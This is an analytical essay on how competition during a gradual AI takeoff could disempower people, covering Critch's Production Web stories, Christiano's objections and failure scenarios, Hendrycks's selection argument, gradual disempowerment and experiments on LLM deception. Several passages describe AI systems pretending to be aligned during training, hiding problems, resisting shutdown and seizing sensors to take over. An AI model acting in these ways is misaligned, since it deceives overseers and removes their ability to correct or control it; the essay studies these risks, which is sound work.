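Critch suspected that changing the terms on which companies compete might be easier than getting one company to resist competitive pressure, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one hungry member into leaving the group. He still wanted developers to build AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside, and he thought both kinds of work were probably necessary. He didn't work out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable or how to reduce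 it, but he wanted people to take the problem seriously before anyone had a convincing solution.

A process like this also leaves nobody to blame. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later wrote *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, first by whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. They argued that an earlier classification had missed some risks because it assumed that an AI system's creators share a single intention.

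### Time to react, and no reaction

When OpenAI argued for a gradual takeoff in 2023, it assumed that people would use the extra time to notice problems and correct them. In the Production Web story, people have years to do this. Every stage happens in public, and many people are worried well before the end, but each step makes somebody money and gives customers something they want. Regulators who stepped in early would have to take away popular software because of a harm many steps in the future, but if they waited until the harm was obvious, they would have to cut off people's food and housing.

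In this respect the story is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky's complaint that governments reacted to Covid at their own leisurely pace. A pandemic makes people ill from the start. In one of Critch's faster versions of the story, governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the automated economy appears to benefit everyone.

Version 1c is the most troubling for gradualists because the governments in it respond with sensible measures that still fail because other countries undercut them. Extra time would help only if governments used it to reach an agreement with each other.

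One reviewer, who had every researcher he mentored study the post, thought nearly all the scenarios exaggerated how efficient economies are. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes turn against a product. He expected that more detailed scenarios could address most of these problems. I'd guess he is right about the slow versions, which only require less automated companies to fall behind eventually.

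### The fast versions

Critch also told stories in which everything happens much faster. In one, the flash economy, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and, to get people using it, releases free software that negotiates deals. Developers use the software to build organisations that trade without anyone running them. There are dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information chosen to make companies more willing to deal with the organisations. One gives away houses, and many homeowners also get free cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation.

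In the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day until they run out of materials. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three organisations divide the planet between them to avoid a war, and people die out for the same reasons as in the slow versions.

In a shorter story, the flash war, two hostile countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Everyone dies in both versions of the story, whether the system retaliates automatically or misinforms human officers who have public orders to retaliate.

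Critch asked readers not to focus too much on speed, because he thought these processes could arise at any speed. If so, a gradual takeoff is not the cause of the Production Web, though it could still contribute by giving more developers time to catch up. A fast takeoff can also be multipolar. The flash economy has many competitors from the start because CoinMart gives its software to everyone.

The stories are also no reason to prefer a faster takeoff among the same competitors. If the Production Web formed ten times as fast, companies would be under the same pressure and people would have a tenth of the time to agree on limits. Critch noted that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to step in. One commenter on his post thought a slower takeoff makes this kind of failure less likely, but helps much less than it does against a single AI that turns on its makers. A faster takeoff would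 end the competition only if one developer won outright, a case Critch left out of his post.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who expects a fairly gradual takeoff, doubted in the comments that competition alone could do all this. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders. If oxygen were running out, its AI should warn the board and work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. He thought competition explained why companies produce so much, but not why people stop receiving the proceeds.

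Critch answered with a story about a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board would like the others to stop cutting back on oversight, but they never reach an agreement. Each company becomes a little less responsive to people, although its AI has followed instructions.

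Christiano replied that such an AI is badly misaligned. He argued that if it serves its owners only when they check on it every day, and the checks stop it from acting quickly, it has exactly the fault that alignment researchers are trying to fix. The two were partly using "alignment" in different senses. Critch treated it as a matter of degree and thought people would deploy systems aligned enough to be useful to each owner, but perhaps not enough to keep everyone safe.

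They also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano gave an example in which people on average reinvest 99% of their income and one investor reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the investor's original share is multiplied by

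G^(s/S − 1)

where G is the factor by which the economy has grown, s is the investor's rate and S is the average rate. With Christiano's numbers this comes to 0.69, so the investor loses a little under a third. On either estimate, selection against generous investors is very slow, and a small part of such an enormous economy could keep everyone comfortable.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early part of a takeoff, when boards give up supervision to gain speed. The formula is much less reassuring for this period. If supervision halves a company's growth rate, the company keeps only a tenth of its original share once the economy has grown 100-fold, and a hundredth once it has grown 10,000-fold. Whether competition is dangerous therefore depends on how much keeping AI under control slows a company's growth, which depends largely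 on how well alignment research has gone.

Critch's second answer was that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate with each other better than the societies do. Christiano asked for an example. He pointed out that American manufacturers who gave their methods to Chinese ones would lose to manufacturers who sold theirs, and that selling would also be better for America. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained, but this doesn't explain why their owners would lose out.

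Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would intervene. If AI advisers were honest, they would tell the leaders of the major powers that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. Shulman thought the handful of governments that control most of the AI industry could probably agree to stop, since they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

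Shulman did think competition mattered, because it would be the main reason people gave poorly aligned AI so much freedom. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the story would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either of the two failures. Critch agreed.

### Which failures need misaligned AI

Christiano (2019), *What failure looks like*, contains two earlier stories about gradual failure. In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime, for example, and investors grow richer on paper. As the systems improve, they increasingly get these results by hiding crimes and manipulating investors. People correct the measures until the work becomes too complicated, then hand that to AI as well. Some states try to slow down but quickly fall behind economically and militarily. There may never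 be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence because influence would help them achieve whatever other goals they have. They behave well in training because good behaviour gets them deployed, and developers who reward systems for seeming nice also reward the ones that are pretending. Small failures give people some warning, but if people are good at fixing them, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take major action. Eventually a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of breakdowns, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer need to.

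Shortly after Critch's story appeared, Christiano published one about a society that handles AI more competently than he expected. People can't follow what the machines are doing, so they judge them by results. When a factory colludes with its auditors to fake its earnings, people penalise the AI and add more checks. Similar fixes work for years. But the machines end up with a strong incentive to prevent any report of trouble, and eventually they take over the cameras and sensors and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere. People could have shut everything down earlier, but a country that did so alone would have become militarily irrelevant.

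In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people can't simply reverse course late in such a process. Once they have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, nearly everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want them to take the work back.

| Story | Part played by misaligned AI | Part played by competition |
|---|---|---|
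| Production Web and flash economy | Disputed: slight at first for Critch, severe for Christiano | Companies give up supervision to keep pace |
| Flash war | None needed, since a false alarm is enough | Each country threatens to destroy the other |
| *What failure looks like*, first part | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | States that slow down fall behind |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | AI seeks influence and hides it | Not essential, though it makes caution costly |
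| Christiano's 2021 story | AI makes results look good | No country can afford to stop alone |

The flash war is the only one of these stories that clearly works if AI has no goals of its own. Even if every AI obeyed its owner, competition could still do serious damage short of extinction, for instance by driving down wages or forcing countries to weaken their rules. Obedient AI would wipe out its owners only if there were some further cause, such as a disastrous mistake or owners who don't mind.

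Christiano also gave takeoff speed more weight than Critch did. He centred his 2021 story on a takeoff of about three years and thought a much slower one would be much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. In 2019 he had written that a several-year takeoff still scared him.

Critch later put more weight on owners who are willing to let companies crowd people out. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimated an 85% chance of human extinction within about 25 years. He attributed 35 percentage points to a loss of control over AI and 50 to "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept this willingly, some because they think AI should succeed humanity. These people would gain power as the process continued,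 until machines replaced them too. This answers Christiano's question differently, because an AI could help bring about such an economy while doing what its owners asked. The outcome then also depends on what those owners want, as well as on how hard they have to compete.

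## The argument that competition selects against AI that serves people

Critch's 2024 estimate relied partly on people who would willingly let machines replace humanity. An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on such people, by applying competitive selection to AI systems as well as companies.

### Three conditions for natural selection

The best-known version is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Natural selection happens wherever all three hold, with or without genes. Web browsers are one of his examples. Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's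 Chrome.

Hendrycks expects AI to meet the conditions easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so developers will make many kinds. New systems inherit designs, code and training data from old ones, and developers imitate whatever works for their competitors. Some systems will attract more users than others. Evolution could be very quick, because its speed depends on the number of generations, and millions of AI generations might fit into one human lifetime.

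Hendrycks points to the Price equation as the formal basis for all this. It gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar means the average over the population. The covariance measures selection and is negative if systems with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The E term measures how much the trait changes during copying.

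Suppose half of all AI managers consult people before big decisions. Each manager that consults people leaves one copy, and each that doesn't leaves two. Copying is exact. The covariance between consulting and number of copies is −1/4, and the average number of copies is 3/2, so the share that consults falls by 1/6, from a half to a third. After five generations, the share is about 3%.

By the same equation, the share of managers that consult people would rise if customers insisted on them, because those managers would leave more copies. Lewontin's conditions therefore establish that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour.

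Hendrycks's argument also depends on the claim that selection will favour selfish AI. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. An AI told not to get *caught* breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will sometimes do better. An AI that people find hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Animals sometimes help each other, mostly when they are related or can expect something in return, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI that surpasses them at everything.

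He also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its successors taught themselves, and large language models have picked up abilities that their makers did not plan or predict. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence of selfishness in AI systems, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what its users want.

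### Bostrom's case for a singleton

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two scenarios in which competition selects against things people value. In the first, "uploads", which are human minds running on computers, save money by buying specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language and finally for making decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves spend more and lose ground to the rest. The process could end in an immensely rich society in which nobody is conscious. In the second scenario, workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, because friendship, art and play no longer help anyone compete.

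Bostrom saw two ways to protect beings who enjoy life for its own sake. People could stop ruthless competitors from arising, or change the conditions of competition so that enjoying life is no longer a handicap. He thought the first could help only a little, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He suggested pursuing the second by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their human qualities.

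But a country that did this would grow more slowly than one that didn't, so selection would begin again between countries. The slower country might even give up its policy once it saw that it was falling behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could reliably control evolution, because it would have no rivals to fall behind. He thought such an authority could leave most areas of life alone.

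Bostrom's conclusion is conditional, and he said there was no strong reason to think that these scenarios were the default or that they weren't. His argument concerns the long run, so its importance for an AI takeoff depends on how quickly selection works.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole institutions, and its version doesn't require AI systems to be selfish. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

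Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages they would spend on coffee. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand over decisions to AI as well, under the same pressure for speed that Critch described. Schools and employers may stop training people for jobs that they expect machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without.

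A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could also give the state much more influence over what they read and believe. People might try to protect their position through politics, but companies that profit from automation would also have money to spend on politics. Institutions can normally restrain one another, so it is dangerous for all of them to change at once.

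Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Bostrom had drawn nearly the same distinction, between competitors who drive others to extinction and competitors who only reduce the others' share. He thought even the milder outcome would be a disaster because of the resources it would waste.

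The argument doesn't establish that people who become dependent will be neglected. Pensioners and children do little paid work, but states support them, partly because other citizens care about them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the citizens who care still have economic power. A society in which nobody's work was needed would be new, so history offers little evidence either way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people, much of the competitive pressure would stall too.

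### How fast selection works

Suppose fully automated firms produce 1% of output and grow 30% a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow 10% a year. At the start, the automated firms produce 1/99 as much as the others. Each year that ratio rises by a factor of 1.3/1.1, so they reach half of all output after

t = ln 99 / ln(1.3/1.1) ≈ 27.5 years

If the automated firms double every year instead, they get there in 7.7 years.

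| Growth of automated firms | Share after 18 months | Share after 10 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 1.1% | 2.4% | 53 years |
| 30% a year | 1.3% | 5.1% | 28 years |
| 100% a year | 2.4% | 80% | 8 years |

In the example, firms with people in charge keep growing and after 28 years produce about 14 times as much as at the start. Their owners could therefore be very rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. The example by itself leads only to relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would also require the automated firms' larger share to turn into control over things people need, for instance through land prices or politics.

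The important quantity for takeoff is the difference in growth rates multiplied by the time competition runs unrestrained. The growth rates are logarithmic, so the difference is 0.17 a year in the first case and 0.60 in the second. When the product reaches about 4.6, the automated firms produce half of output. A longer takeoff therefore increases exposure to this competition if the growth difference stays the same.

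A short takeoff leaves little time for competition to select against AI that serves people, but the selection can continue afterwards. Over the 18 months in Gan's scenario, even firms that double every year would barely change the economy. They would have to outgrow the others about 21-fold each year to make up half of it in that time. But if several strong competitors emerge from the takeoff, they will keep competing, with better AI and probably a larger difference in growth. The selection stops only when that difference disappears or someone restrains competition.

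Real firms can also change type. A company that sees automated rivals pulling ahead can dismiss its managers instead of slowly losing customers, as companies do in Critch's Production Web, and the shift would be faster than in the table. But companies may also find ways to keep people in charge while growing almost as fast. If they grew 10% a year and automated firms grew 11%, the automated firms would need about 500 years to reach half.

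### Experiments on AI systems under competition

Nobody has measured this growth difference for AI that serves people, but researchers have begun to test how competition affects AI systems.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another language model simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for harmful content.

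The biggest change came in Qwen's social media posts. After training with comments, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of contests, and the proportion of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The paper reports this as a 188.6% increase, though about 95% of the posts still contained no disinformation. Llama also became more popular, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In sales, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but most of the changes were small.

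El and Zou's headline figures for elections need care because they combine results from two models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen. They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. So the persuasion worked outside the simulation, but the test doesn't show whether the false claims were the reason.

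In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had accurate information about its own abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, had only the bidders' statements. After a session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. Without any permission to deceive, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures also rose for the other five models.

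However, all six had lied in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, so the experiment shows deception increasing from a very high level. Gemini won every contract even when Ying and colleagues steered the revisions towards honesty, though it still used deception in about 40% of its turns. Deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations. Qwen won in all nine unfamiliar scenarios after revising towards deception, and in two thirds of them after revising towards honesty. Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, meaning that no other strategy could spread in a population of deceivers. But they allowed only one revision, which is too few to establish that, and the agents had no reputations to lose.

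*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Hendrycks's argument. The researchers gave 20 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were altered versions of a successful agent's. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so none could scheme.

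One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged agents one unit for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote. The average founder lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, so both put similar pressure on the population at first. Accuracy started at 37% in both markets, then rose to 94% in the one with fines and fell to 10% in the one with token charges. In the market with token charges, the average agent wrote about half as much, and the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

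When Pilgrim and colleagues instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. The comparison separates the two parts of the Price equation. Rewriting the instructions may have improved accuracy slightly, but selection in the token market more than reversed any improvement. The market favored short answers because they used fewer tokens, not because they were wrong, but a model that shows less of its working makes more mistakes.

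The token market is unusual because its customers pay full price for nonsense. The result applies best where buyers can't or don't check what they get, since the same process produced very good calculators when buyers could check.

Selection doesn't always reward AI systems that exploit each other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Willis and colleagues, who had models write complete strategies for a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but mutual cooperation leaves both better off than mutual betrayal. When successful strategies multiplied, the cooperative ones usually took over. The paper also mentions a similar study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those built on GPT-4o.

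The number of competitors may matter too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested deployed models in a game where players contribute to a common target and risk losing out together if they miss it. In a population of one small group, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it did better than its neighbours even though it hurt the group. With a 90% risk of loss, groups chosen by selection met the target in 47% of games, against 76% for groups chosen at random. With at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model when the risk was moderate or high, although the winner could change when the researchers removed one of the candidates. This is slightly worrying for a world with a few leading AI developers, which may care more about beating each other than about how well they all do, though a game among language models is thin evidence about companies.

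None of these experiments gave AI systems a chance to take resources from people or resist control, so they don't test the most alarming part of Hendrycks's argument. They support the more modest claim that competition pushes AI systems towards whatever behaviour wins, including behaviour nobody asked for. Whether the result serves people depends on who decides what wins and how much of the systems' behaviour they can see.

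### Developers choose what to copy

AI systems multiply mostly because people decide to run more of them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders can select for obedience and gentleness. AI engineers can also predict some effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, which makes the process less like natural selection. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI, but they accept that superintelligent AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

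The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar line between "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem setting is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty when the damage could be irreversible. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve.

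The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the claim that AI will become selfish simply because it evolves, but it is less reassuring about side effects. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and the token market got wrong answers in the same way. Breeders of AI can correct a side effect they notice, but a company has much less reason to correct one that harms only other people.

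Domestication also does little to answer the argument from Kulveit and colleagues. In their scenario, companies can keep full control over which AI systems they copy and choose obedient ones every time. People still lose influence because companies no longer need them as workers, and well-behaved AI could make that happen sooner.

### Patient AI and stable goals

An AI that serves people might not have to grow more slowly than one that doesn't. In 2019 Christiano described the strategy-stealing assumption, that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with aligned AI could do too. If the best strategy is to reinvest every penny for fifty years, an AI working for people can do the same and then give them the proceeds. The growth difference in the worked example would then be zero, and people who began with 99% of the economy would keep 99%.

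Carl Shulman had argued something similar in 2012 about settling space. Settlers who want to fill the universe with happy lives can put nearly all their resources into expansion at first and turn to happiness once there is little left to claim, so their values barely slow their expansion. This directly challenges Bostrom's 2004 scenarios, in which minds that care about more than growth are at a continuing competitive disadvantage.

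Christiano listed several ways he expected the assumption to fail. The most obvious is that aligned AI may be harder to build or slower to use, which would make people's AI a worse competitor. People also have to eat and breathe during those fifty years, and a rival could threaten them with a disease that doesn't affect machines. They must also be able to collect what they are owed at the end. Bostrom doubted that property rights would always hold against much more powerful competitors, and someone who has lived for decades on the returns from machines would have little to rely on except the law.

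The reply therefore works best for people who already own a lot, have trustworthy AI and live under a government that protects them. It is weakest early in a takeoff, which is the period Critch worried about.

Another hope is that AI could stop values from drifting. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that digital systems could preserve complicated goals for an extremely long time by storing exact copies, comparing them and correcting errors. If every competitor's AI did this, no new and more ruthless goals would appear by accident. In the Price equation, the term for changes during copying would be close to zero.

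The covariance would remain even if copying were perfect. If one AI in a hundred cares only about growth and grows faster than the rest, perfect copying preserves its goal along with all the others, and it still takes over. Stable goals therefore stop the drift among many actors only if the AI systems that serve people can grow as fast as the others, as Christiano and Shulman hoped they could. In 2004, Bostrom granted that error correction could eliminate random mutations. But he thought learning and new combinations of minds could still produce unexpected motives, and that preventing this entirely might require a society in which nothing was allowed to change.

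Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman were most confident about a case with much less competition, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. That institution would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The value of stability also depends on the goals that people start with, since a mistake in them would last just as long.

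### Law and agreements

Governments already heavily influence which companies succeed. A factory can't legally cut costs by employing children, and Section 5 of America's Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive sales claims like those El and Zou found. Such rules, like the fine in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, make bad behaviour a losing strategy. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies would do this too. In the worked example, if a tax cut the automated firms' growth from 30% to 20%, they would reach half of output after 53 years instead of 28.

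Bostrom objected that a country with such rules loses to countries without them. How soon it loses depends on how much the rules slow its growth. Suppose a country has half of world output and grows 10% a year under its rules. If the rest of the world grows 11% a year, the country still has 48% of output after ten years. If the rest grows 30%, it has 16%. Ordinary safety and consumer laws probably slow growth by an amount closer to the first case, which helps explain why they have survived international competition. A rule that kept people in charge of every important decision might slow growth as much as in the second case once AI was much faster than people.

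Legislators also have to act in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the twentieth century's technology arrives ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A gradual takeoff gives legislators more time, but this only helps if they act before the companies they want to regulate have grown rich enough to write the rules. And if keeping people in charge turns out to be expensive, the rules will have to cover every country that could otherwise outgrow those that comply.

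## When one developer pulls ahead during a gradual takeoff

Competition can select against AI that serves people, but only while several competitors are about equally strong. A gradual takeoff supposedly produces such competitors because it gives followers time to catch up. But if one developer pulled far ahead while takeoff was still gradual, the competition might end, and people would have to worry about the winner's power instead.

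Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could easily gain such an advantage during a gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who cited Christiano usually concluded that no single project could dominate, since rivals would always be close behind and could join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo accepted the prediction but still saw a chance of 30% or more that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

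### How a short lead could become decisive

Kokotajlo argued from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would win about nine times in ten if it attacked the world of 1910. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and planes would have been nearly helpless against those built 30 years later. No country conquered the world, because none got 30 years ahead of all its rivals.

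If progress speeds up, though, a lead of the same length in calendar time covers more of it. At ten times normal speed, a six-month lead is worth five years of normal progress. A lead worth 30 years of normal progress would be only three years long at ten times the speed and less than four months long at a hundred times, and technology companies often have leads of that length. In Kokotajlo's story, the leading project is six months ahead midway through takeoff, which he compared to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His multipliers give 5 to 50 years, so a six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as normal.

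Critics have argued that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to pull ahead. In a simple model offered in reply, every project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. The leader can use its own secrets as well as everything its rivals publish, so it can stay ahead of each rival even though the rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones faster, the lead grows.

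Secrecy is hard to maintain. A company that hides its innovations can't sell products that would reveal them, so it may run short of money and lose to rivals that do sell. Employees also leave and talk, and spies get in. But Kokotajlo doubted that these pressures would speed up as much as the technology, because people would still work in ordinary companies on much the same computer networks. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Investors had also supported AI companies through years of losses. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

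A leader can also lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Talented people and investors prefer the company they believe is winning, and a popular product brings in data that can improve the next one.

### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later decided that the argument contained a serious mistake, which none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two developers to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each developer relies entirely on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nearly all the leader's progress comes from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance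 between them then grows only a little, and because both are going much faster, the second car can cover it in far less than three seconds.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that a fixed share s of the leader's new ideas comes from its own secret research, that the rest comes from public research, and that developers with more ideas make proportionally faster progress. When progress becomes k times as fast, the lead measured in ideas grows by a factor of k^s, while the lead measured in time changes by a factor of k^(s − 1). For a developer that starts six months ahead and a tenfold speed-up, this gives:

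| Share of the leader's new ideas from secret research | Lead in calendar time | Lead in progress at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 30% | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 18 days | 6 months |

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed something close to the top row. With a more realistic share, the leader gains some ground in ideas, but the follower is only weeks behind. He concluded in the *Review* that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

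Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the table, a company with a constant 30% share ends up only a year's progress ahead, so his guess holds only if the share keeps rising or a much smaller lead is enough. One reader suggested that spying and leaks might speed up much less than technology, which would help the leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in past periods of rapid growth, but he didn't know whether it would outweigh the effect of shrinking leads.

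Christiano agreed with part of the conclusion. He thought a major country could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could use AI-assisted lobbying and activism to take control of the government. He usually imagined that the company's own AI had already taken over the company.

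### How close the followers are in late 2026

Most attempts to measure leads compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

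These figures depend a good deal on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Raschka found that earlier open-weight models were also a few months behind at release: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Kimi K3 by 95. These lags show no obvious trend.

Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had reported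 a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has widened again.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) illustrates Kokotajlo's point about speed. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. With the same lag, the ratio would be about 3 if closed models improved twice as fast and 256 if they improved ten times as fast.

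However, open models have been improving faster than closed ones on this measure, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I wouldn't rely on that, because some of the followers' speed comes from copying, which helps less as the gap closes.

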